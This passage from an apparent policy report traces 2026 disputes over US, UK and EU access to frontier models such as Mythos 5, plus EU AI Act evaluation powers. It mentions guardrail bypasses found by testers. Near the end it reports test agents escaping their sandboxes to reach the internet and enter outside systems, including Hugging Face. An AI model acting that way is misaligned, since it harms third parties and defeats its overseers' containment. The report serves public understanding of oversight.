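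In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised to give the American government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to have its own engineers help the evaluators. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the two weeks' work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

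Anthropic argued on the first day that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do, but the controls lasted 18 days. The technical argument may have helped, especially as Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. But the company also had to make concessions and needed support from senior officials.

### Why other countries' institutes took alarm

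AISI had tested both models before the directive, so it lost nothing it needed for its pre-release work. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reproduces the House of Lords proceedings of 16 June, in which the minister answering for the government said that developers respected the institute and added, "That is why it has early access". One peer said that the institute had found ways round the models' guardrails before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this. Anthropic said only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which does not rule out narrower ones.

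The minister's explanation may well be right about how AISI first got the models, but it had no bearing on whether AISI could keep them. The directive covered every foreign national, including British civil servants at a respected institute. AISI regained access quickly, and by 25 July it was running Mythos 5 with its cyber classifiers off, in the tests that went wrong.

Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told the regulatory news service MLex in July that the American moves had unsettled the leading national institutes. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the United States to share relevant information before taking similar action again. Kim also saw growing concern that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group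 at a strategic disadvantage.

The delegates asked only for advance notice, which an institute needs to plan weeks of work on a model that its developer may have to switch off the same evening. Notice would not have given them access, and the June executive order did not promise foreign institutes notice or access.

The home government has a reasonable case for getting access first. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it earliest, and a government will want to repair its own systems before others learn of the flaws. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that such government access is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate, but objects that the executive order bases access on a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot see the criteria. Chatham House argued that restricting foreign safety institutes does nothing for American readiness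 and weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. Giving the American government access first is compatible with Chatham House's position if its agencies review a model quickly and then let allied testers have it, but nobody had published a rule requiring this.

On 3 August 2026, five senators wrote to the administration about access to American AI models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that allies might come to doubt whether American systems would be available when needed. The senators asked which agencies decide, how a company can appeal, how the administration would avoid cutting off users in allied countries, and what the legal basis is for informal demands that officials back with the prospect of an export control. They gave the administration 30 days to reply. By the end of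 that period, Anthropic had released another model that the UK AI Security Institute had not seen.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, alongside a public version called Fable 5.1. The Financial Times reported that the company had given Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations but not to AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials told the newspaper they feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out.

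The official British account is in a letter from Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Kelly quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear, when it released Mythos 5.1, that nobody outside the United States had access to it. He added that the institute spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies and had long-standing arrangements to test the major developers' models. His main evidence that those arrangements still worked was that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which came in the same week as that of Mythos 5.1.

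De Zoete was defending his institute to a committee already annoyed with it, but his point about other countries is useful. If Anthropic had lost confidence in AISI after its agents attacked outsiders in July, that would have been a reason to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but not from every other foreign organisation. A ban on all foreigners therefore fits a decision about nationality better than a judgement on one tester. ENISA, which received the older Mythos 5 that month, did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

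It is still unclear who decided on the ban. In its announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad. It had used nearly the same words about Mythos 5 on 30 June, when the government had just approved the organisations that could have it. The export controls were no longer in force by September, so any coordination was formally voluntary. But after the June shutdown, Anthropic had reason to consult officials before sending a more capable model abroad.

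### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic each declined to comment to at least one of the two outlets, and the White House did not reply to either.

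Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If a model on general sale is withheld from AISI until launch, AISI loses the chance to test it before release and may not get the versions without safeguards. AISI loses more with a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic doesn't sell to the public, because it can't test the model at all if Anthropic leaves it off the list of approved organisations.

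The reports show that the White House made the request and that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before they appeared, but not that the request caused the withholding. Politico wrote only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request so far, and the reports don't give the date when the White House first made it.

The strongest evidence for a connection is the senior American official's remark to Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is literally true, the policy already applied on 1 September, and Mythos 5.1 was one instance of it. The policy as the official described it would still allow AISI to test a model once American agencies had finished, so it is compatible with AISI having tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. The Cabinet Office, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges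 AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, said that AISI had tested Astra "only last week", close enough to the launch that the Americans could have gone first. Or the two companies may simply have handled their models differently, because OpenAI's was meant for wide release and Anthropic's for a few approved users.

Anthropic most likely cleared its list of Mythos 5.1 users with officials who wanted American organisations to get access first, and the September reports probably revealed a practice that had been developing since June. This is an inference, and Anthropic could instead have decided alone that a foreign release wasn't worth another dispute with the Commerce Department, which would have had the same result for AISI.

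The official cited where the companies were based and the need to secure American systems, but did not mention AISI's competence or the July incident. The incident would have been an easy justification for keeping dangerous models away from AISI. Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September, during a trip on which he promoted AISI as a world leader in AI safety. This did not prevent the request, and in the same week Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

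The British government insisted that it was working closely with Washington and played down the effect. But Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had already reported British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models, under a security framework that the administration refused to publish. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, had called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He argued that Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a network of foreign institutes testing American models before release can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, better testing would not make AISI more welcome in Washington and might make it less so.

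### First in line on a small budget

CAISI has never had much money. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) puts its share of the 2026 federal budget at $10 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million, perhaps including money from other sources. By either figure, AISI has at least five times as much. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, the congressman sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. That would be slightly more than AISI has. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

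CAISI's political position is also insecure. No statute prevents an administration from reorganising or closing it. The *CAISI Letter*, which US senators wrote in June 2026, describes CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for the leading American laboratories, but also cites a press report headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit". Transformer described officials competing for control of AI policy within the administration, but expected CAISI to have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was drafting.

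AISI had more technical capacity than CAISI, but in June Anthropic promised early access to "designated government partners" in the United States, along with substantial computing power for their research. The company had worked with the American government on testing for nearly two years, so the promise partly extended existing agreements. But it made the new commitments while negotiating an end to an export ban, a form of pressure that only its home government could apply.

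The phrase "first in line" also covers more agencies than CAISI. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the June order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and setting the threshold for special treatment. Neither the Treasury nor CISA is a specialist model tester, and in April CISA did not have access to Mythos Preview. Five months later the White House wanted American agencies to see every new frontier model before AISI did. CISA gained its role much more through the president's order than through any reputation for testing AI.

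Skill still matters in CAISI's case. It found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and its verdict on Fable 5's safeguards gave Anthropic the support of a respected American body during the June dispute. A home government with a good testing team can use its access better, and may be less likely to impose a ban because of a weak report. But its priority access does not depend on the team, and a foreign government has no equivalent claim.

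### How the hold ended

The Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. According to the Reuters summary, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), American developers may now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the reversal in London the next day. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters by publication, so the first accounts of the reversal came from the British side.

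The usual figure for the length of the interruption is 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the reversal. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for the same reason, the interruption had begun by 1 September and lasted about six weeks.

The reversal removed an American objection but did not oblige any company to share a model. OpenAI's cooperation afterwards is well documented. GPT-6.2 Astra was newer than any model involved in the September dispute, and late in the year AISI ran it with its safeguards off against AISI's Zero Energy network. Ordinary customers can't get that configuration, so OpenAI must have supplied it, but this alone doesn't show that AISI had the model before release.

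Evidence about Anthropic is weaker. AISI's 23 October analysis covered Mythos 5, which it had first tested before the model's launch in June, so it does not show that Anthropic had resumed sharing newer models. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but NDTV Profit does not report him naming any models. Such claims are hard to check because the government gives no running commentary on what it is testing, as Narayan told an MP who asked about several companies' models in January, in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

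Diplomacy is the better-documented explanation for the reversal. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for it, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. The administration's general position was also softening. On the Friday before the announcement, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, a requirement that would have seemed unlikely a few weeks earlier.

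During the interruption, AISI published unfavourable results on GPT-6 Astra, which American officials could use, and an account of the security changes it had made since July. Either publication could have given officials a reason to want British testing back, but neither Narayan nor the reports of the reversal mentioned them.

Diplomacy appears to have reopened access, but AISI's standing probably helped indirectly by making the request easier to agree to. Britain had a working institute, existing arrangements with both companies and three years of results, so Narayan could ask Washington to restore something specific. A minister from a country without such an institute would have had to ask American officials to approve an untried tester, which is harder to grant in two weeks. Executives who had found AISI's reports useful may also have supported him at the summit, though there is no public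 record of what they said.

Evidence from other countries would help to test this. If Washington also raised no objection to tests by the South Korean or Canadian institutes, the reversal was part of a general change of policy and owed little to AISI or Narayan. If it made an exception only for Britain, the reason could be either AISI's strength or the closeness of the alliance, and it would take statements from American officials to tell which.

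Nothing made public in October prevents the White House from repeating its September request. The request did not need a law, and the companies know from June that officials can turn to one. A University of Surrey paper, written in response to the June directive, advises countries to negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. According to AISI, the April 2024 partnership between the British and American institutes already covered sharing access to models as well as joint testing. But that agreement was between two testing bodies, and the White House, which made the September request, had not signed it. To prevent the hold, a guarantee would have had to bind both the White House and the Commerce Department's export licensing.

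## How the EU's cybersecurity agency got access, May to September 2026

In April 2026 no EU body could test Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that AISI had examined within a week of its announcement. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is a cyber defence agency with no power to demand access to a model. It would have been an unlikely choice if companies gave access only to testers with a strong reputation.

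### OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's offer

The European Parliament's internal market committee discussed Mythos Preview at a hearing on 6 May. It had invited Anthropic, which declined, citing short notice. IAPP reports that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that her office had held talks with Anthropic but had not obtained access. She nevertheless referred to "our analysis of the model", which presumably rested on published material and what Anthropic had told her staff. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the hearing that the lack of access was no "doomsday", because companies were already repairing flaws with less sophisticated models.

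OpenAI then wrote to the Commission, around 11 May, to offer access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who was leading the talks for OpenAI, wrote that the company wanted Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure to be properly defended and had begun to contact member states. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, welcomed the offer but could not yet say who would use the model. He named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients.

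By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times. Regnier described "good exchanges" but would not speculate about access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, he avoided the question and said that an offer like OpenAI's would be an ideal outcome with Anthropic too. Five weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, the public still did not know whether the EU had asked for it. Regnier was more direct about the law, saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it.

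In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups also pressed the Commission in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology. They warned that the EU's cyber security rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg reported on 1 June that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defenders. This was an offer, though some headlines treated it as access already granted. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* cites an ENISA official who confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access.

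### Which models, and how long the wait was

The models changed during the negotiation. When Anthropic made its offer, Project Glasswing members were using Mythos Preview. Nine days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners, and ENISA eventually received that model. By then, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Announced or released | ENISA's position on 10 September 2026 |
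|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April | Offered around 31 May; no report that it arrived |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber (OpenAI) | Offered by 11 May | Offered to the Commission, which had not chosen a recipient in May |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | Testing it |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | Date not reported | Had already received it |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | No access |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Testing it |

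Press outlets gave different figures for the delay because they counted from different events. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. The Next Web reported a delay of five months, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also gave three months but counted from Anthropic's offer, made slightly before the release of Mythos 5.

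Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing 54 days after announcing Mythos Preview. The Commission confirmed 102 days later that ENISA was testing a Mythos model, so most of the five-month wait came after Anthropic had agreed in principle.

### What delayed access after the offer

heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, so ENISA would have to send Anthropic whatever it wanted the model to inspect, which could include source code, network plans or unpatched flaws. Anthropic also monitored how Project Glasswing members used the model. ENISA could end up giving an American company a list of weak points in European infrastructure.

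AISI got around a similar problem by asking about harmless substitutes. That method works for measuring what a model can do, but it is much less useful to an agency that wants to find flaws in the software its members run.

ENISA also needed a secure way to use the model. Anyone who stole its login could have used one of the world's most capable hacking tools. Journalists had raised this risk in May, and Regnier had promised only that the Commission would take any necessary precautions. In early June, Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the priority was to agree on terms and set up a framework for secure access.

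In July, Mythos 5 agents being tested at AISI attacked outsiders over the internet. On 9 September, the day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic published an assessment of four models, including Mythos 5, that had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. ENISA therefore needed to contain the model as well as protect it from theft by intruders. Neither the Commission nor ENISA has explained how ENISA does this.

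In its July *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission also asked ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, to set up a shared, secure testing platform by the end of 2026. Participants would bring their own access keys, pay their own costs and choose their own tools. ENISA would decide who could use the platform and would combine the results. The platform would include cyber ranges modelled on critical infrastructure. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 before the platform's deadline, so it presumably used a simpler arrangement.

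American restrictions made access harder, with the June ban on foreigners using Mythos 5 coming less than two weeks after Anthropic's offer. The ban ended on 30 June, but Techzine reports that the model then remained available only to approved American organisations. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Commission said Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". The Commission also said it would intensify its talks with the company.

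The ban accounts for only 18 of the 102 days. It is unclear how much longer American officials kept foreign partners away from Mythos 5, because nobody has published the date they allowed Anthropic to supply ENISA. Officials could have been the main obstacle until September, or they could have agreed in July while Anthropic and the Commission were still arguing about terms.

*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber by 10 September. ENISA could evidently meet OpenAI's security conditions, so a lack of secure facilities probably doesn't explain the whole delay with Anthropic. However, Anthropic may have set stricter conditions, and OpenAI made its first offer about three weeks before Anthropic did.

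In its Action Plan of 7 July, before the episode was over, the Commission complained that access to the most capable cyber models depended on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions" with unclear criteria. It promised a blueprint by the end of the year describing which European organisations should get such models and under what security conditions. The blueprint should also set out what the EU would do if a company or a foreign government withdrew access. It will create no new obligations for developers, and Virkkunen told reporters that the plan would come with no new legislation, according to The Record. The blueprint could make a future request easier for a company to accept, but it would not have removed the American restrictions.

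### What ENISA received

ENISA can use Mythos 5 only for defensive work, and its access doesn't extend to Mythos 5.1. The Next Web notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA has. Most of the details that would show how deep the access is aren't public, such as whether ENISA can switch off the classifiers, read the raw chain of thought or compare different versions. These details aren't public for GPT-6 Astra either.

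The word "testing" is ambiguous. In its Action Plan, the Commission distinguishes between checking whether a model is useful for a security task, such as finding flaws or responding to an incident, and evaluating the model's risks and how well its developer has controlled them. The Commission says the two need different skills and resources, and it intends the planned platform only for the first. It has not said which kind of test ENISA is running on Mythos 5, but the limit to defensive use suggests that ENISA is testing how well the model can help defenders.

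It is unclear whether those terms would allow a simulated attack like the ones AISI runs. Anthropic might well consider such a test defensive, because security firms routinely attack their clients' systems to defend them. ENISA would probably want to run one, because in a July paper on frontier AI it recommended common European benchmarks that would include tests on cyber ranges and simulations of chained attacks (ENISA 2026).

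ENISA had apparently published no results for either model by early December 2026, about 12 weeks after the Commission's confirmation. It may have shared findings privately with member states. A defence agency that finds unrepaired flaws has good reason to keep them secret until the software's makers fix them, but it can still publish general results about a model's abilities, as AISI has done.

### Why the companies agreed

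The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new legal powers made any difference. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. A spokesperson is unlikely to say that a company gave in to a threat, so the reasons have to be inferred from the order of events and from who received what.

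OpenAI's offer is the easiest to explain. Europe is a large market, and Osborne was writing to governments that might become customers as well as to the Commission. The offer also made OpenAI look cooperative while Anthropic was being criticized for keeping its model from Europeans, and Regnier drew that contrast in public. The AI Act's enforcement powers can't explain why only OpenAI made an offer in early May, because they would soon apply to both companies. ENISA's competence can't explain the offer either, because OpenAI made it before the Commission had decided that ENISA would use the model.

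Osborne's stated reason may still have been sincere. Letting defenders use a model before attackers have something similar makes Europe safer, and OpenAI gave up little by doing so. But if OpenAI had wanted an expert assessment of its model, it would have asked who was going to assess it.

Several things may explain Anthropic's offer at the end of May. Parliament could not force the company to act, as the declined invitation had shown, and the 30 members addressed their letter to Virkkunen. If the letter had any effect, it probably pushed the Commission to negotiate harder, and Commission officials travelled to San Francisco that month. OpenAI's offer added pressure by making Anthropic's refusal look like a choice. The August powers also gave Anthropic a reason to settle on its own terms while access was still voluntary.

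A less political explanation is that Anthropic was expanding Project Glasswing anyway. Techzine reports that the programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200, including NATO. According to heise, Anthropic had also signalled, in the week before the offer, a wider release of models of the same class. If Anthropic was already planning to admit about 150 more organisations, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would have been an obvious candidate even without a letter from Parliament, because admitting NATO but not ENISA would have been hard to justify to EU officials.

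There is no sign that the Commission ordered Anthropic to give ENISA anything. The Next Web misleadingly presents ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act working as intended, and says that Article 55 lets regulators examine the most capable models. Article 55 places duties on developers, the Commission's right to obtain a model comes from a different article, and ENISA does not enforce the Act. In November, Virkkunen said that enforcement of the Act always starts with requests for information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 4 December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far sent only such requests over the summer's AI agent incidents (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

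The law may still have worked as a threat. ENISA's access became public less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, and the Commission had said in advance that it would use them if necessary. But a company worried about those powers would have had most reason to satisfy the AI Office, and the model went to ENISA for defensive use. Anthropic offered the EU a place in a programme it already ran for other defenders, on conditions similar to theirs, so the offer looks more like a partnership than compliance with a regulator.

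The dates when other foreign members of Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 would help settle the question. If NATO or a company in Japan got the model at about the same time as ENISA, American clearance probably caused the delay, and the AI Act had little to do with the timing. If they had it weeks earlier, the problem was specific to the EU, and the August deadline may have helped resolve it.

ENISA got Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, which no foreign organisation had. American control also explains this better than any judgement of ENISA's skills does. American organisations had been using Mythos 5 since June, so the American government had little left to gain by keeping it from an ally's defence agency.

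ENISA's technical standing appears to have mattered least. Its July paper contains no original tests and relies largely on work by security companies, national agencies and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' networks. ENISA also acknowledged that it might need more capacity if AI tools found a wave of new flaws. The lack of tests is unsurprising, since ENISA did not yet have Mythos, but the paper would have given a company looking for expert evaluators little reason to choose the agency.

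ENISA could, however, also offer Anthropic help in dealing with the software flaws that frontier AI finds. One company told the agency that it had published about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025, close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and about 500 a day once it used tools based on frontier AI. Finding flaws at that rate helps defenders only if somebody can sort them, warn the right organisations and get the flaws repaired. ENISA could help with this work because it runs the EU's vulnerability database and works with the national teams that respond to cyber attacks. It also suggested that European institutions pool their incident reports and malware samples, which could train defensive AI and "serve as leverage in procurement negotiations". That would give the EU something to trade besides access to its market, although ENISA did not claim to have used the data this way with Anthropic.

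### ENISA's access compared with AISI's

AISI usually tests models before release, whereas ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after its release. The gap was much smaller with GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested shortly before its release on 3 September and ENISA had by 10 September. The Commission gave no starting date, so ENISA could have received Astra a little earlier, but no report says so. The two bodies had equally poor access to Mythos 5.1.

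AISI ran Mythos 5 in July with the model's cyber classifiers off, and it probably saw several versions of Mythos Preview. ENISA is not known to have had comparable access. Its place in Project Glasswing guarantees only that it can use the model, and it may have the same version as the banks and software companies in the programme.

The UK and the EU differ most in their published results. Anyone in Brussels who wanted to know what Anthropic's models could do to a company network still had to rely on figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Commission's own Action Plan cited AISI's research on the growing length of cyber tasks.

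There is no public evidence that ENISA's work has changed any model or its safeguards. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers in 2025 after repeated government testing of unreleased safeguards. ENISA, by contrast, started with a model that had been in use for three months and already had a successor. Anthropic could still fix any weakness ENISA found in the safeguards or use the finding for a later model, but no one has said whether the terms require ENISA to report weaknesses or Anthropic to respond.

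## The access the EU can demand under the AI Act

ENISA had to wait until Anthropic and OpenAI offered it their models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to open a general-purpose model for examination and fine it for refusing. It has been able to use these powers, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent many requests for information but, as far as the public record shows, had not ordered any company to give it access.

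### The Commission's powers and the companies' duties

The Commission will usually begin with Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). The article lets the Commission ask a provider, the company that puts a model on the market, for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check its compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, can also prompt a request if it gives its reasons.

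The European Commission's *Article 92* (consolidated text as of July 2026) allows the AI Office to examine a model on two grounds. First, it can check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. Second, it can investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models, and for this it need not request information first. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then demand access through a programming interface (a connection for sending requests to the model automatically) or by other technical means, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Its request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal.

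The second ground applies in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. Article 90 lets the panel send one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but doesn't oblige it to.

Under Article 93, the Commission can act on its findings by asking a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

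Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access or for giving incomplete or misleading information, without having to show that its model is dangerous.

Article 55 only imposes duties on providers of the most capable models, though some press reports mistake it for the source of these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* likewise places the office's powers in Articles 91 and 92. Under Article 55, providers must test their models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission would use Article 92 to check whether a company had met these duties.

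### How deep the access can go

For access, the Act mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The Commission set out the details in a regulation that it adopted on 20 July 2026. The page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gives 10 August as the date the regulation enters into force.

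*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to the model's weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it, and to its internal state during use, which evaluators may inspect and modify. The European Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, as long as this suits the purpose of the evaluation. This white-box access is deeper than any AISI is known to have had to a closed model.

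The regulation also covers ways a company could obstruct a test while appearing to cooperate. Companies must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds and make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators asked. Britain negotiated a similar promise about logs.

That last rule probably covers safeguards that would hide what a model can do, but the regulation doesn't mention them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) points out that the Act itself does not require tests of a model both with and without its safeguards. If a company's staff already use a version that does not refuse requests, the Commission can ask for that version too. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a company train one.

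The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly as evaluators, choose experts from a standing list or hire them through a tender. It must take into account whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the choice, because the people with the most experience testing frontier models often work for groups that test them by agreement with the companies. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the panel and co-founded Apollo Research, one of the four groups to which OpenAI promised deep access in November. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify such experts, but a company could object to them in writing.

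### From the first question to a fine

Suppose an American company sells a model in the EU, and a security firm shows that agents built on it can shut down a simulated power network. The AI Office asks the company for its test results, and the company sends a summary that leaves out the tests it ran without safeguards. The office finds the summary insufficient and consults the AI Board, and the Commission then orders access to the model.

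| Step | Legal time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Company answers the information request | Set by the Commission | 6 weeks |
| AI Office reviews the answers | None | 4 weeks |
| AI Office consults the AI Board | None | 2 weeks |
| Company provides access | Set by the Commission | 3 weeks |
| Evaluators test the model | None | 4 weeks |
| Commission prepares preliminary findings | None | Several months |
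| Company responds to the findings | At least 21 days | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Commission decides on a fine | Five years from the conduct | Several months |

The first estimate is based on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that were public by 14 October and that the companies answered on 24 November. The estimate for testing uses the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as enough for most evaluations. The others are guesses. Even on these fairly quick assumptions, the evaluators would not finish until 19 weeks after the first question. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 12 weeks after Mythos 5, so a company could easily have replaced the model by then.

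If the scientific panel sent an alert about the power network, the AI Office could skip the information request, which would shorten the process to about nine weeks on the same estimates. The company could ask for more time or challenge the order in the EU courts, though a challenge would not automatically suspend the order.

A fine would take much longer. The company can answer the preliminary findings in up to 50 pages, see the evidence against it and dispute what the Commission may disclose. In the closest precedent, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and fined it two years later, in December 2025. The five-year limit restarts with each new step in an investigation, up to a maximum of ten years, so a company can't escape a fine just by delaying.

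In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before the procedure ends if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests an infringement. It can, for example, keep a model off the market, which appears to let it stop a release.

### Models that are not yet on the market

AISI's most useful work takes place before release, where the Act is weakest. Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, and the definition of these, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* gives the definition of a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. On a plain reading, a company that has trained a model in California and plans to release it next month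 does not yet have to give the Commission access to it.

The interim measures complicate this reading, because the Commission could hardly keep a model off the market if the Act had no effect before the model's release. But a regulation that implements a law can't extend it, and a company whose release the Commission blocked would probably argue in court that this regulation does. The Act may also cover some models that a company never sells, since the Commission's guidelines count certain internal uses as placing a model on the market.

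The question became practical after agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. In July an OpenAI agent used a previously unknown flaw in its test environment to reach the internet and then entered Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without permission. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes both incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, adds that Google had disclosed a similar case, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems.

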